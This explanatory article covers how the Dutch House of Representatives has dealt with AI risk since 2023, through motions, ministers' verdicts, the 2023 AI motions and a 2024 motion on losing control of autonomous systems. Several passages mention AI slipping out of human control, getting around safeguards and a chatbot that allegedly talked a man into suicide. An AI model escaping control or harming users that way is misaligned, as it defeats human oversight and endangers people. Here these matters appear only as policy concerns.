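# AI existential risk in the Dutch House of Representatives since 2023

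## What can the Dutch House of Representatives make a cabinet do?

The House of Representatives (Tweede Kamer) is the directly elected, 150-seat lower house of the Dutch parliament. The cabinet of ministers and state secretaries governs the country and is accountable to the House. Since 2023, members of the House have tabled motions, questioned ministers and held hearings about the risk that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe or escape human control. This is a small part of the House's work on AI, which mostly deals with government offices, schools and the economy.

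The House can block bills and budgets, because they need its approval. It has much less power through motions, which are short texts that state a view or ask the cabinet to act. The only motion a cabinet must obey is a motion of no confidence, which forces it to resign.

### From the floor to the vote

Any member who has the floor may table a motion on the subject under debate. One signature is enough, so a party with a single seat can put a motion before all 150 members. Under the Rules of Procedure of the Tweede Kamer (2026), the motion must be short, clear and in writing, and the member must read it out.

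Members do much of their arguing with ministers in committee debates, where they cannot table motions. A member who took part and wants to table one can announce this after the minister's first round of answers. The full House then holds a *tweeminutendebat* (two-minute debate), in which each party group has two minutes to speak, including the time it takes to read out its motions. Two minutes is too short to argue a case about human extinction, so the reasoning behind a motion is usually in the record of the committee debate. Of the 439 plenary debates in 2025, 280 were two-minute debates, according to the House's yearly statistics, *Staat van de Kamer 2025* (2026).

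The first signatory may change or withdraw the motion until the vote. Even a very slight change gives the motion a new number, which makes the record harder to search. In the Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Kunstmatige intelligentie* (2023), which records the votes on three AI motions in April 2023, two of the motions have new numbers only because a second member had signed them.

The mover can also hold a motion over, which postpones the vote. Often the minister has asked for this because more information is coming. Sometimes the mover thinks a later vote is more likely to succeed. On 25 March 2025, the Speaker could not establish the result on a motion by Van Waveren of the centrist party NSC (Tweede Kamer, 2025). He chose to wait a week, until all 150 members could be there, and said he expected to win. A motion held over lapses if the House has not voted on it by its first sitting twelve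 weeks later, unless the House decides otherwise. Every motion still held over lapses when the parliamentary session ends.

Members normally vote by show of hands, group by group, with each group counting for all its seats. The Speaker then reads out which groups were in favour. The record names the groups but gives no vote totals, so a long list of supporters can mislead. In April 2023 fifteen groups and single members backed a motion for an AI coordination centre, but it failed because the five groups opposing it included all four governing parties. If the result is unclear, or if any member asks, the House votes by roll call. A tie defeats the motion if every member is present. Otherwise the House votes again at a later sitting, and a second tie defeats the motion. The Tweede Kamer's *Agenda* (2024) for 12 November 2024, for example, schedules a second vote on a tied motion about prisons.

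### What an adopted motion is worth

According to the Government of the Netherlands' *Parliament's rights and duties*, the cabinet does not have to act on a motion unless the motion withdraws the House's confidence. In that case, the minister or the whole cabinet must resign.

A House vote may not change the Dutch position abroad, where much of the policy on advanced AI is made. In March 2025, the House passed a motion against the European Union's plan for financing rearmament by 73 votes to 71, with support from three of the four coalition parties. The Dutch position on the plan did not change. DutchNews.nl (2025) reported that the Netherlands could no longer block the plan because Prime Minister Dick Schoof had already backed it at a European summit. The finance minister promised to take the vote into the talks on funding.

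Before the House votes on a motion, the minister gives a verdict on it. Speaker Vera Bergkamp set out the permitted verdicts in a letter, the Tweede Kamer's *Beoordelingskader voor moties* (2022), which applied to the motions of 2023 and most of 2024. In a later letter with the same title, the Tweede Kamer's *Beoordelingskader voor moties* (2024), Speaker Martin Bosma asked the cabinet to use a revised list from 19 November 2024.

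| Verdict | Meaning | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Take over (*overnemen*) | The minister agrees with the whole text, and the House skips the vote if no member present objects | Throughout, though since November 2024 as a separate offer |
| Leave to the House (*oordeel Kamer*) | The minister has no objection and thinks the motion adds something to existing policy | Throughout |
| Advise against (*ontraden*) | The minister objects | Throughout, since November 2024 for reasons of substance only |
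| Superfluous (*overbodig*) | The motion supports existing policy, repeats a promise or states the obvious | Since November 2024 |
| Untimely (*ontijdig*) | The minister asked the mover to hold the motion over and the mover refused | Since November 2024; earlier ministers could ask, but then had to choose another verdict |
| Unacceptable (*onaanvaardbaar*) | The minister objects fundamentally, and adoption could cost the minister or the cabinet their position | Throughout |

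The change of 2024 affects how one should read the older verdicts. Under the 2022 letter a minister was supposed to offer to take over a motion that changed little or nothing, and to leave it to the House if a member objected. "Leave to the House" in 2023 could therefore mean that the minister was doing the thing already. Ministers also used "advise against" for motions they had no quarrel with in substance. (A small trap for readers of English: in the Dutch House of Representatives' *Rules of Procedure* (2024), the official translation, a motion that a minister has taken over is "adopted", although nobody voted on it.)

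Bosma's letter added that when the House adopts a motion against a minister's advice on substance, the cabinet must explain how it will carry the motion out, as soon as possible and without being asked. After the House adopted two digitalisation motions against advice on 3 December 2024, officials drafted a letter to the House, with a covering note entitled *Nota Kamerbrief aangenomen ontraden moties*. They did the same for a motion that passed on 3 June 2025, and *Nota Kamerbrief aangenomen ontraden motie* (2025), from the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties (the interior ministry), is dated nine days after the vote. The cabinet has no such duty for a motion the minister did not oppose. A mover who wants to know what became of one asks through the committee.

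A motion is closed once it is discharged (*afgedaan*), which means the cabinet has stated that it has dealt with the motion, wholly or in part. The statement can be very brief. One ministry's table, *Moties* (2025), lists a June 2024 motion that asked for independent advice on parents seeking compensation after the childcare benefits scandal. The table's explanation for the discharge is that a law firm produced the advice in December and the cabinet sent it to the House. It was easy to tell that this motion had been dealt with, because it asked for a document. When a request is vaguer, the minister has far more room to decide what counts as dealing with it.

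Members dissatisfied with a minister's response can ask questions, call the minister back to committee or table another motion. Sandra Beckerman of the Socialist Party (SP) tabled another motion for victims of gas-extraction damage in the north. In Tweede Kamer proceedings, she described a small pile of adopted motions that the cabinet had carried out only partly or not at all, and she asked the House to demand that the cabinet carry them out. As a last resort, the House can pass a motion of no confidence. Openly defying a majority is also politically risky because the minister needs that majority for the next bill. The risk depends, however, on members continuing to press the minister.

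It also depends on how many other motions there are. In 2025 members tabled 4,440, the House voted on 3,888, and it adopted 2,373, or 61 per cent of those it voted on. In a debate on his plan to ration motions, Henri Bontenbal, leader of the Christian Democrats (CDA), argued that their number had made them less effective, and he cited the House's own reports going back to 2009 (Tweede Kamer, *Wijziging van het Reglement van Orde*, 2025). He said groups would choose their motions more carefully if they could table fewer. Michiel van Nispen of the SP replied that a group might run out by October, and that a quota would not separate silly motions from sensible ones. Bontenbal granted that the numbers had other causes, including cabinets that carried out the House's wishes badly. Only the CDA voted for the plan (Tweede Kamer, *Stemmingen Wijziging van het Reglement van Orde*, 2025), and members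 still table motions in large numbers.

### Questions, promises and papers

Motions are the most visible tool, but members can also question ministers. They can send written questions at any time, and a minister who cannot answer within three weeks must tell the Speaker why. Members ask oral questions on Tuesdays, but in 2025 they got to ask only 76 of the 929 they proposed.

An undertaking (*toezegging*), which is a promise a minister makes in debate, may be worth more than a motion. It needs no majority, the minister has chosen the words, and a public register has tracked undertakings since 2022. Bergkamp told members that they did not need a motion if they already had an undertaking. A member who secures an undertaking and then drops the motion may have achieved more than one who wins a vote, but that achievement will not appear in any voting record.

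Committees also invite outsiders. At a round table (*rondetafelgesprek*), the guests sit together and exchange views with members, while at a classic hearing members question them one at a time. Neither produces a decision, but an initiative paper (*initiatiefnota*) can. Any member may write one on any subject, but it must contain points for decision and a section on costs. The committee that receives it must debate it, and members may table motions in that debate, which they can't do in an ordinary committee debate.

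### The cabinets since 2023

Three cabinets have dealt with these motions.

| Cabinet | In office | Coalition | Caretaker from | Lead on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rutte IV | 10 January 2022 to 2 July 2024 | VVD, D66, CDA, ChristenUnie | 7 July 2023 | Alexandra van Huffelen (D66), state secretary for digitalisation |
| Schoof | 2 July 2024 to 23 February 2026 | PVV, VVD, NSC, BBB | 3 June 2025 | Zsolt Szabó (PVV), then from June 2025 Eddie van Marum (BBB), state secretaries for digitalisation |
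| Jetten | From 23 February 2026 | D66, VVD, CDA | – | Willemijn Aerdts (D66), state secretary for digital economy and sovereignty |

The VVD is conservative-liberal, D66 is social-liberal, the ChristenUnie is a small Christian party, the PVV is Geert Wilders's far-right party, and BBB is a farmers' party. The interior ministry led on AI under the first two cabinets, while the minister of economic affairs handled AI in business. Under Jetten, the lead moved to the ministry of economic affairs.

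A caretaker cabinet is one that has resigned but stays on until its successor takes office. Caretakers governed for more than half of the time between January 2023 and February 2026. Under a caretaker cabinet, the House can declare a subject controversial and postpone it until a new cabinet takes office, and ministers can easily justify leaving large decisions to their successors. The Schoof cabinet also lost two parties, the PVV in June 2025 and NSC in August. The three parties in the Jetten cabinet won 66 of the 150 seats in the election of 29 October 2025, short of a majority, so the opposition can pass any motion it agrees on.

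### Four words for what might go wrong

Members and ministers do not always distinguish between the following terms, which can make a motion seem stronger or weaker than it is.

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would qualify, even if everyone survived it. Catastrophic risk is the wider class of very large harms, including those from which humanity would recover. If someone used AI to design a virus that killed fifty million people, that would be catastrophic but not existential.

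Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. This can lead to large or small harms. For example, a program that its owners could not shut down might only run up a bill. An AI can also cause great harm without any loss of control, as with the fifty million deaths, where the AI did what its user wanted.

Superintelligence means AI that outperforms the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. The term does not imply any particular outcome. Those who fear it reason that people would struggle to correct a system so much more capable than they are, and that losing control on that scale could be existential. Each of these claims needs its own argument, and a member can want rules against loss of control while doubting that superintelligence will ever arrive.

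### Small requests and large ones

Motions differ enormously in what they would cost a cabinet. From light to heavy, the requests run roughly as follows.

1. **A study.** The cabinet commissions or writes a report, like the advice on compensation in the childcare case.
2. **Talks.** A minister raises a matter with companies, experts or other governments. One of the April 2023 motions asked for talks with organisations about reducing AI's risks to society.
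3. **A plan.** The cabinet must set out what it intends to do. Another of those motions sought a single vision on new AI products.
4. **A position abroad.** The Netherlands must argue or vote for something in Brussels, at a summit or in treaty talks.
5. **Money or law.** The cabinet must pay for something, set up a body or propose binding rules. The rejected AI coordination centre belongs here.

The order is rough, since a serious study can take more work than a sentence in a speech abroad. Some motions contain no request and are left off the scale. One such motion, in the proceedings of the Tweede Kamer (2025), would have the House declare that members should debate substance and not obstruct each other's use of their instruments. Bontenbal's group usually votes against such declarations, and in a Tweede Kamer paper on the quota he called them mostly superfluous at best.

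The scale measures what members wanted, not whether they changed a Dutch position. Showing that they did requires evidence that the motion asked for a specific position, that the Dutch position differed afterwards, and that ministers credited the motion in official papers, such as a letter to the House or negotiating instructions.

Almost anything a minister does later can pass for compliance if the House made no specific request. If the request made no difference, the House may only have endorsed what the cabinet was already doing, and the verdict "superfluous" strongly suggests this. The credit requirement is meant to rule out coincidence, because Dutch positions on AI also change when the European Commission, other governments or AI companies change theirs. The rearmament vote meets the requirement for a specific request but not the one for a difference.

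The credit is the weakest of the three. A minister loses nothing by thanking the House for a motion that made no difference, and one who changes course to avoid a motion may leave no written record of the reason. A motion that fails the test may still have had some influence, but nobody can show that from the public record.

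## What did the House ask for in 2023, and how were those motions closed?

On 4 April 2023 the House voted on four motions about AI in general, alongside nine about algorithms in government offices. It adopted three of the four. None of them mentions extinction, catastrophe or loss of control. One, on research into AI safety, is related to existential risk because some researchers in that field study how people could lose control of an AI system. In January 2024 the cabinet closed the other two adopted motions, wholly or in part, by sending the House a policy paper on generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code.

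### The debate of 25 January

The motions arose from a dispute over an advisory report. In 2018 the government asked the Scientific Council for Government Policy (WRR), an independent advisory body, for advice on AI. In late 2021 the WRR delivered a report of about 500 pages with ten recommendations. The WRR called AI a "system technology", meaning one that changes all of society, as electricity and the combustion engine did. The cabinet took about a year to reply.

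The House's committee on digital affairs discussed that reply on 25 January 2023, eight weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Micky Adriaansens, the minister of economic affairs, and Van Huffelen, the state secretary for digitalisation, answered for the cabinet. Four members attended, including the one who chaired the debate. Nobody in the 36-page verbatim record, the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een commissiedebat* (2023), raises human extinction or an AI that people can no longer stop.

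Danai van Weerdenburg of the PVV thought the cabinet's reply an insult to the WRR. Six ministers and state secretaries had signed the eighteen-page document, but in her view it answered almost every concrete recommendation with phrases like "we are working on it" or "Brussels decides that". She cared most about the WRR's proposal for an AI coordination centre. Adriaansens answered that the cabinet shared the goal but had chosen other means. Officials from different ministries now met in a committee on digitalisation, regulators were to coordinate through a new directorate at the data protection authority, and about 500 companies, universities and public bodies worked together in the Netherlands AI Coalition.

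Van Weerdenburg wanted an independent body because, she said, the House would otherwise have to rely on ministers' own letters to know whether anything had happened. Adriaansens replied that a centre outside government would move responsibility away from the ministers who should hold it. That is a reasonable argument about who should do the work, but it doesn't answer Van Weerdenburg's question about who would check it. The way the cabinet later closed the 2023 motions lends her complaint some support.

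Queeny Rajkowski of the VVD, whose party had requested the debate, came closest to discussing catastrophic risk. She wanted Adriaansens to press in Europe for people to always know when they are talking to a machine, for more cooperation with like-minded countries such as Japan and Canada, and for "value alignment AI". By this last term she meant ways to ensure that advanced AI always keeps acting on values people consider important. She made that point on behalf of the Party for the Animals as well, but did not say what might happen if AI stopped acting on those values.

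Adriaansens thanked her for an "innovative suggestion" and promised to take it into the EU's decision-making, where governments were then negotiating the AI Act. But the promise was not among the five undertakings the chair read out at the end of the meeting, and nobody objected to the omission. Those five were about such things as a study of digitalisation's environmental effects and the difference between two surveys of digital skills. The minister's promise was therefore on record, but the House had no listed undertaking to hold her to. Members returned to the European negotiations in October, with a motion on the EU's Telecom Council.

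Van Huffelen told the committee that she worried more about social media algorithms than about ChatGPT. On social media, she said, outsiders could not tell why one user saw different information from another, or why a search could land someone in a bubble of hatred. To show what ChatGPT could and couldn't do, she read out its fluent answer to a question about the data protection authority's capacity and pointed out that the answer had no substance.

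Adriaansens also listed what the government was already funding, including ROBUST, a long-term research programme on trustworthy and explainable AI that had started at the beginning of 2023. NWO, the Dutch Research Council, was contributing €25 million and her ministry €7.5 million.

Van Weerdenburg ended by requesting a two-minute debate so that she could table motions. Rajkowski said she saw no need for one, but she tabled a motion in it too.

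### Four motions on 28 March

The House held that debate on the evening of 28 March, straight after another two-minute debate on algorithms and data ethics in central government. Members tabled fourteen motions in the two debates. These four were about AI in general:

| Motion | Request to the government | Minister's advice | Vote on 4 April | Catastrophic risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No. 986, Dekker-Abdulaziz (D66) | Consider how it can encourage new scientific research on AI safety, for example at an organisation such as NWO | Leave to the House | Adopted unanimously | Touches on it |
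| No. 996, Van Weerdenburg (PVV) and Van Haga | Adopt and carry out the WRR's recommendation of an AI coordination centre, and report on progress soon | Advise against | Rejected | No |
| No. 997, later 1002, Rajkowski (VVD) | List the negative consequences and excesses that the use of AI could bring to Dutch society; talk to organisations about how they take responsibility, ahead of the AI Act, for reducing AI's risks to society; report by the summer of 2023 | Leave to the House | Adopted | Not named |
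| No. 998, later 1003, Dekker-Abdulaziz (D66) | Arrive at an integrated vision of the use, the potential and the risks of new AI products, such as generative AI | Leave to the House | Adopted | Not named |

The SP, GroenLinks, PvdA, Volt, DENK, BIJ1, Party for the Animals, SGP, BBB, JA21, PVV and Wybren van Haga's group voted for the coordination centre, as did Den Haan, Gündoğan and Omtzigt, who each sat alone. The four coalition parties and the far-right FVD voted against. According to the Tweede Kamer, all of these groups and members except Van Haga's group voted for Rajkowski's motion for a list of harms and Dekker-Abdulaziz's motion for a vision. The voting record does not include the reasons for his group's votes.

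D66's vote on the centre is also a little odd. In January, its MP Hind Dekker-Abdulaziz had pressed the cabinet about a centre of expertise on AI and left open whether she would table a motion for one. In April, her party voted down the PVV's motion for one. But in October, Dekker-Abdulaziz and Rajkowski (2023) cited the same WRR advice in *Motie van de leden Dekker-Abdulaziz en Rajkowski* and asked the government to look into a Dutch advisory body on AI. Perhaps the PVV's wording was too firm for a coalition party, or perhaps D66 did not want to defeat its own cabinet with the PVV's help.

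Adriaansens had advised against the motion on the grounds she gave in January, that there was no point in adding a centre to the three existing forms of cooperation. Van Weerdenburg replied that she didn't want an extra body and would be content to build the centre out of existing organisations, but she wanted someone to chase the minister. Adriaansens kept to her advice, though she accepted that the cabinet should watch whether its own arrangement worked. Neither the Tweede Kamer's *Kunstmatige intelligentie*, the record of this debate, nor the motion contains anything about what the centre would have done in an emergency. The motion tasks the centre with identifying "opportunities and risks", bringing officials together and helping to plan legislation.

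### What did Dekker-Abdulaziz mean by "alignment"?

Of the four motions, no. 986 is the most likely to be about catastrophic risk, based on its use of the English terms "AI alignment" and "AI safety".

Dekker-Abdulaziz tabled motion no. 986 in the debate on government algorithms. She had requested that debate because of concern about TikTok, which the cabinet had just told civil servants to keep off their work phones. She first read out a motion about who may see the data that government bodies collect. She remarked that this left her seventeen seconds for no. 986, which she read out without explanation. The rest of the debate (Tweede Kamer, *Inzet algoritmes en data-ethiek binnen de rijksoverheid*) was mostly about discrimination and the public register of government algorithms. No member asked her about AI safety, and the only question she got was about the other motion.

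In *Motie van het lid Dekker-Abdulaziz* (2023), Dekker-Abdulaziz explained alignment as bringing AI applications into agreement with "our norms and values", an idea she credited to the WRR. She concluded that AI would develop best on this principle, and that this required new research, "also called AI safety research".

Technical researchers usually define alignment more narrowly, as making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. A few minutes later, Renske Leijten of the SP gave the House an example of how a system can meet that definition but not the motion's. She described an algorithm that Rotterdam used to look for welfare fraud. By her account, it would give a high risk score to a single woman on welfare with another nationality. If the city wanted a program that ranked people for fraud checks, and the program did so, it was aligned in the researchers' sense. It was still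 badly misaligned in the motion's sense, because discrimination breaks Dutch norms.

An AI that escaped human control and did great damage would meet neither definition, because nobody intends that outcome and it would violate society's values. A scientist who wanted to study loss of control could therefore have cited motion no. 986 in a grant application with some justification. But so could a scientist studying bias in hiring software, and the government could have satisfied the text of the motion by supporting only the research on bias.

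The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch group that campaigns on extinction risk, nevertheless counted the motion as support for its cause. After holding a public debate in Amsterdam, it wrote that parliament had already passed a motion for more research on AI safety and alignment, but it did not claim credit. Rajkowski and Lammert van Raan of the Party for the Animals, whose parties were behind the alignment proposal in January, sat on the panel, so at least two members heard "alignment" used in connection with catastrophic risk. Dekker-Abdulaziz's text gives little reason to think she had that meaning in mind in March.

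Support for more funding also came from outside parliament. In *Giant AI goes down the European road* (2023), published the same month, TNO, the country's large institute for applied research, endorsed a call for robust funding of AI safety research. It wrote of an "existential need" for such support, referring to how badly the research needs money, not to human survival.

Van Huffelen described no. 986 as a proposal to do research on AI safety and left the decision to the House. But Dekker-Abdulaziz had only asked the government to consider how it can encourage such research, so the government could comply just by considering the question. It could also have pointed to ROBUST, which NWO was already funding and which overlaps with AI safety if the term is defined broadly.

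The House passed motion no. 986 unanimously, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Inzet algoritmes en data-ethiek binnen de rijksoverheid* (2023), but the motion asked for little and was easy to support. The House rejected five of the ten motions from that debate that went to a vote. All five would have tightened the rules or supervision for algorithms, and Van Huffelen had advised against each of them. The unanimous vote on no. 986 therefore shows that nobody objected to research. It is weak evidence that 150 members were worried about where AI was going, and no evidence that they expected a catastrophe.

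### Chatbots that wanted to be human

Rajkowski said her party had wanted a debate about AI's benefits as well as its risks, but recent examples of what chatbots had said to users had alarmed her enough to table her own motion. She quoted chatbots saying "I want to be human" and "please be my friend". She also cited a report in that morning's *De Telegraaf* about a young man in Belgium who had died by suicide after a chatbot allegedly talked him into it.

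Van Weerdenburg interrupted to ask whether the user might have typed something that invited such an answer, for instance by telling the chatbot to imagine it was a person trapped in a machine. Rajkowski granted that this was possible but thought it should make no difference. She said that the output should fit Dutch norms and values whatever anyone types, that a chatbot asked for a discriminatory algorithm should refuse, and that this was what her motion was about. This is alignment in the same sense as in no. 986, although she did not use the word this time.

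Van Weerdenburg agreed about the norms but asked members to keep the discussion clean. She said that AI had not reached the stage of thinking and talking on its own, and that the frightening examples came from what users had typed. "Who knows, we may get there one day", she added, though she hoped not. This was the only remark in either debate about AI acting by itself, and she made it to set the subject aside.

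The motion is so broad that a list of the "negative consequences and excesses" of using AI could have included an engineered virus or a system that nobody could switch off. The list could also have stopped at cheating in schools, fake friends and lost jobs, which were the worries members had raised. Adriaansens shared Rajkowski's concerns and spoke of great risks if people did not handle AI well, but she did not name any. She seemed most interested in the part about talking to organisations, which was also the easiest part to do.

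### Rutte on a pause, and Dassen's impact analysis

Some people outside the House were asking for much more. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit organisation, published an open letter calling on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted governments to step in if the laboratories did not stop voluntarily. They were concerned partly about loss of control, arguing that companies were racing to build systems that even their makers could not reliably understand or steer. In the article in which TNO endorsed the letter's call for research money, Jasper van der Waa, an AI researcher at TNO and Delft University of Technology, wrote that self-regulation by industry rarely works. If he is right, a voluntary pause has little chance of success.

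In June 2023 Prime Minister Mark Rutte rejected a pause. A Dutch pause would have had little direct effect, because the companies training the largest models were mostly American, but a prime minister could still have argued for one in Brussels or at the first government summit on AI safety, held that November at Bletchley Park in England. Of the government's 2023 answers on AI covered here, this is the only one that responded to a proposal made explicitly because of catastrophic risk.

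In September Laurens Dassen, the leader of the pro-European party Volt, proposed a motion asking the caretaker cabinet to have every ministry analyse how the government's use of AI would affect the jobs of the future, policymaking and the way officials work. Rutte thought this bureaucratic, but the House adopted the motion.

Dassen's 2023 motion has nothing to do with catastrophic risk. Volt's later proposals on the subject went much further. The motion still shows how a cabinet closes a request it does not much like, because it ended up in the same annex as Rajkowski's and Dekker-Abdulaziz's motions.

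### One motion from start to finish: no. 998

Dekker-Abdulaziz argued for motion no. 998 by saying that the big technology companies were racing to release the best AI product and that the Netherlands was not ready. She said the government's 2019 strategic action plan for AI was far out of date. ChatGPT was forcing schools to deal with fraud, she said, and companies might start using chatbots for intellectual work. She also saw benefits for the economy.

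No. 998 is narrower than her speech in one respect, because two of its five considerations concern AI inside government. Another mentions an earlier motion for a strategy on education, probably *Motie van de leden Dekker-Abdulaziz en Van Meenen* of 1 February 2023, which sought an AI strategy for schools (Dekker-Abdulaziz and Van Meenen, 2023). According to no. 998, AI's influence reached beyond education, so the government should have one vision for all of it.

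Adriaansens called a vision a very good idea, said she would start on it with Van Huffelen, and left the decision on the motion to the House. The single government-wide document was new, although she said officials were already studying new technologies such as generative AI under an existing work programme.

Before the vote, Rajkowski and Dekker-Abdulaziz signed each other's motions, and no. 998 became no. 1003, the number all later papers use. *Gewijzigde motie van de leden Dekker-Abdulaziz en Rajkowski* (Dekker-Abdulaziz and Rajkowski, 2023) keeps the same considerations. With the second signature, two of the four coalition parties backed a motion that a coalition minister had already welcomed, and little was left to decide by the time the House voted on 4 April.

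The work took nine months. Later in 2023, as a step towards the vision, the government sent the House a letter about generative AI in its own offices. In it, Rijksoverheid (2023) reported on a quick scan of what the technology would mean for government staff, particularly in IT, which found great potential and a need for guidelines. The letter also set out a provisional position on civil servants' use of such tools, on which the state's lawyers and the data protection authority had advised. This was a sensible first response to a motion partly about AI in government, but it had little to do with catastrophic risk.

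Ministers discussed the vision on 12 January 2024, according to the Rijksoverheid's *Beslisnota overheidsbrede visie op generatieve AI* (2024), the memo in which officials asked for approval to send it. The memo lists two reasons for the document: ministers had repeatedly promised the House a vision by January, and the House had adopted the motion. Van Huffelen, Adriaansens and the education minister, Robbert Dijkgraaf, sent the vision on 18 January. Their covering letter, the Rijksoverheid's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2024), names the motion in its second sentence and describes the vision as carrying it out.

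That is strong evidence that the motion deserves credit for the vision. The memo is better evidence than the letter, because officials wrote it to explain to their own ministers why the document existed. It is harder to know whether the cabinet would have written a vision anyway, since ChatGPT was widely covered in the press, the AI Act was nearly finished, and Adriaansens had needed no persuading. The motion at least established that there would be one document for the whole government, and gave members grounds to ask about it when it was late.

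The Rijksoverheid's *Overheidsbrede visie Generatieve AI* is about fifty pages long. It explains what generative AI is and who makes it, then discusses its effects in a chapter with four pages on opportunities and about six on challenges and risks. It then covers existing law, four guiding principles and six lines of action, including working with others, following developments closely, and strict supervision. Among the risks, the trade magazine Computable highlighted pressure on jobs and incomes and the energy that AI systems use. It also reported the cabinet's ambition to be a leader within the EU in safe and responsible generative AI.

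Dekker-Abdulaziz's motion concerned the risks of new AI products but did not specify which risks. The cabinet could therefore carry it out in full without mentioning extinction or loss of control.

### The annex

The government attached to the letter a table of the motions and undertakings that the vision was supposed to settle, but it described their status in three different ways. In the letter, Rijksoverheid (2024) wrote that the vision discharged a number of them. On the government's website, *Kamerbrief bij overheidsbrede visie generatieve AI* (Rijksoverheid, 2024) describes them as "wholly or partly" discharged. In the table itself, Rijksoverheid's *Overzicht moties en toezeggingen die betrekking hebben op de overheidsbrede visie*, the motions are listed as "(partly) discharged or addressed". A member who read only the letter would think the matter was finished, but the table's wording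 is a much weaker claim, because a motion can be addressed just by mentioning it.

Four motions stand under that heading:

- no. 1003, for the vision;
- no. 1002, Rajkowski's list of harms and talks with organisations;
- Dassen's impact analysis by every ministry;
- no. 1075, the October motion to look into an advisory body on AI.

The table gives the wording of each request but not what the cabinet did in response, and it does not distinguish motions that were completely fulfilled from those fulfilled only in part. This hardly matters for no. 1003, because the House asked for a vision and got one. For no. 1002, a reader has to search the vision for the list of harms and the account of the talks. The table also repeats that motion's deadline of summer 2023, although it appears in a document from January 2024.

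Dassen's motion is the hardest to match with what the cabinet sent. He had asked each ministry for an analysis, but no chapter of the vision goes through the ministries one by one. The quick scan of government staff covered some of the same ground, but the cabinet presented it as the answer to a question from Van Weerdenburg. The vision met Dassen's request at most in part, and the annex doesn't specify which part. Van Weerdenburg had feared roughly this a year earlier, when she objected to judging progress by ministers' own letters. Under a separate heading for undertakings, the annex also lists a promise made to her, for a study of AI's impact on society, as fulfilled. The Rathenau Instituut, which studies technology and society for parliament, had supplied the study.

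The table omits No. 986, the research motion, which was the only one of the 2023 group with a plausible link to catastrophic risk. The cabinet therefore did not close it with the vision. The omission is defensible, since a paper on generative AI does not obviously answer a request about NWO grants. But it means that the annex, the main official account of what became of the spring's AI motions, contains nothing on whether anyone considered how to encourage AI safety research.

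In mid-February 2024 the committee sent the government more than a hundred written questions about the vision. Because the questions concerned so many ministries, the answers needed broad and careful coordination, officials explained in the Rijksoverheid's *Beantwoording SO generatieve AI* (2024). The Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2024) records that the House received Van Huffelen's answers on 27 June. The Schoof cabinet took office five days later.

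## What became of the 2024 motion on losing control of AI?

On 22 April 2024 Jesse Six Dijkstra of NSC tabled a motion that mentioned the risk of people losing control of advanced autonomous systems, which none of the four AI motions of April 2023 had done. In December 2024 the two Dutch intelligence services and the counter-terrorism coordinator published a threat analysis, which justice ministry officials counted as carrying out part of the motion. In a single paragraph of their conclusions, the services wrote that AI gaining control over people was not yet a threat to national security and was very unlikely to become one.

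### The big red off switch

Six Dijkstra tabled the motion in a *notaoverleg*, a committee meeting in which members may table motions. Six members attended, and Van Huffelen, by then a caretaker state secretary, answered for the cabinet. They had many letters on digital policy to discuss and spent most of the three hours on topics such as children's screen time, age checks for buying alcohol online and households without internet.

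Six Dijkstra began with uses of AI that he liked, such as a language model that could help new members find their way through old parliamentary papers. He then said his group worried mostly about the next generations of AI. According to the verbatim record, the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een notaoverleg* (2024), he meant self-learning agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) built into the systems people depend on. He said people would have no control over them, because AI could get around the safeguards. Disruption could come from malicious people or from a lack of control, he said, and he asked what anyone could still do "when the big red off switch no longer works".

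Only one of his examples was clearly about loss of control. It concerned AI assistants that have access to a phone's camera and location and slip out of their owners' control. Most of the others need a person who wants to do harm. He cited research in which OpenAI's GPT-4 could exploit 87 per cent of digital vulnerabilities when given text input, while earlier models could exploit none. He wondered how soon malware could adapt itself to avoid detection, and what the country could do if someone infiltrated NL-Alert, the government's system for sending emergency messages to mobile phones. He also mentioned weapons that select targets and faked video calls from loved ones.

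Van Huffelen agreed that it was frightening to see what AI could already do. She said she had no single answer, but that the government had to follow the technology closely, apply the European rules properly and, if necessary, press the button "that we do still have". She didn't explain which button she meant, and it is hard to see how a Dutch minister could stop a model running in an American company's data centre.

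Six Dijkstra also wanted the cabinet to work out scenarios in which AI could disrupt Dutch society and democracy. Van Huffelen took this as a question about international developments, and offered to keep the House informed about talks in the United Nations, the G20, the G7 and the EU. Reporting on the Bletchley summit, which she had attended, she said AI companies had committed to opening their models "somewhat more" to outside safety research. She stressed the "somewhat" and added that far from all companies were doing it.

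Rajkowski of the VVD supported Six Dijkstra on AI diplomacy. In the second round she asked what specifically the Netherlands was arguing for in international talks on governing AI. Van Huffelen did not say in the last round of answers, though the chair closed the meeting by saying that all questions had been answered. Only Six Dijkstra and Van Huffelen spoke about people losing control of AI.

### What did the motion ask for?

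Six Dijkstra had used most of his speaking time and read the motion out without adding anything. *Motie van het lid Six Dijkstra c.s.* (Six Dijkstra, Ceder and Rajkowski, 2024) first notes that most advanced AI development takes place outside Europe. It then warns that further developments could disrupt society, for example through automated cyber-sabotage, mass surveillance or large disinformation campaigns. As a separate consideration, it states that there is "also" a risk of people losing their grip on advanced autonomous systems.

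The motion contains two requests to the government:

1. Map how AI developments can threaten Dutch society and the democratic constitutional state, and which measures to increase resilience would fit in the Netherlands.
2. Draw up an international AI strategy, in addition to the existing international cyber strategy, for the diplomacy needed to counter the development and use of disruptive autonomous systems worldwide.

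Loss of control is one of the reasons given in the motion, but the first request does not mention it. A cabinet is accountable for carrying out the requests, so it could map the threats from hackers, spies and propagandists and say, without stretching the wording much, that it had done what the House asked.

The second request covers the development as well as the use of "disruptive autonomous systems" worldwide, which goes well beyond the research and visions the House wanted in 2023. But the motion doesn't define the term, which could cover an armed drone, malware that spreads by itself, or an AI agent that nobody can switch off. A Dutch diplomat who spent a year on rules for autonomous weapons could fairly claim to be carrying out the request.

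Van Huffelen left the motion to the judgement of the House. She said it was about mapping *international* developments in AI and making a strategy for them, and that the government was already working hard on this. Her summary left out the threats to Dutch society, the resilience measures and the loss of control.

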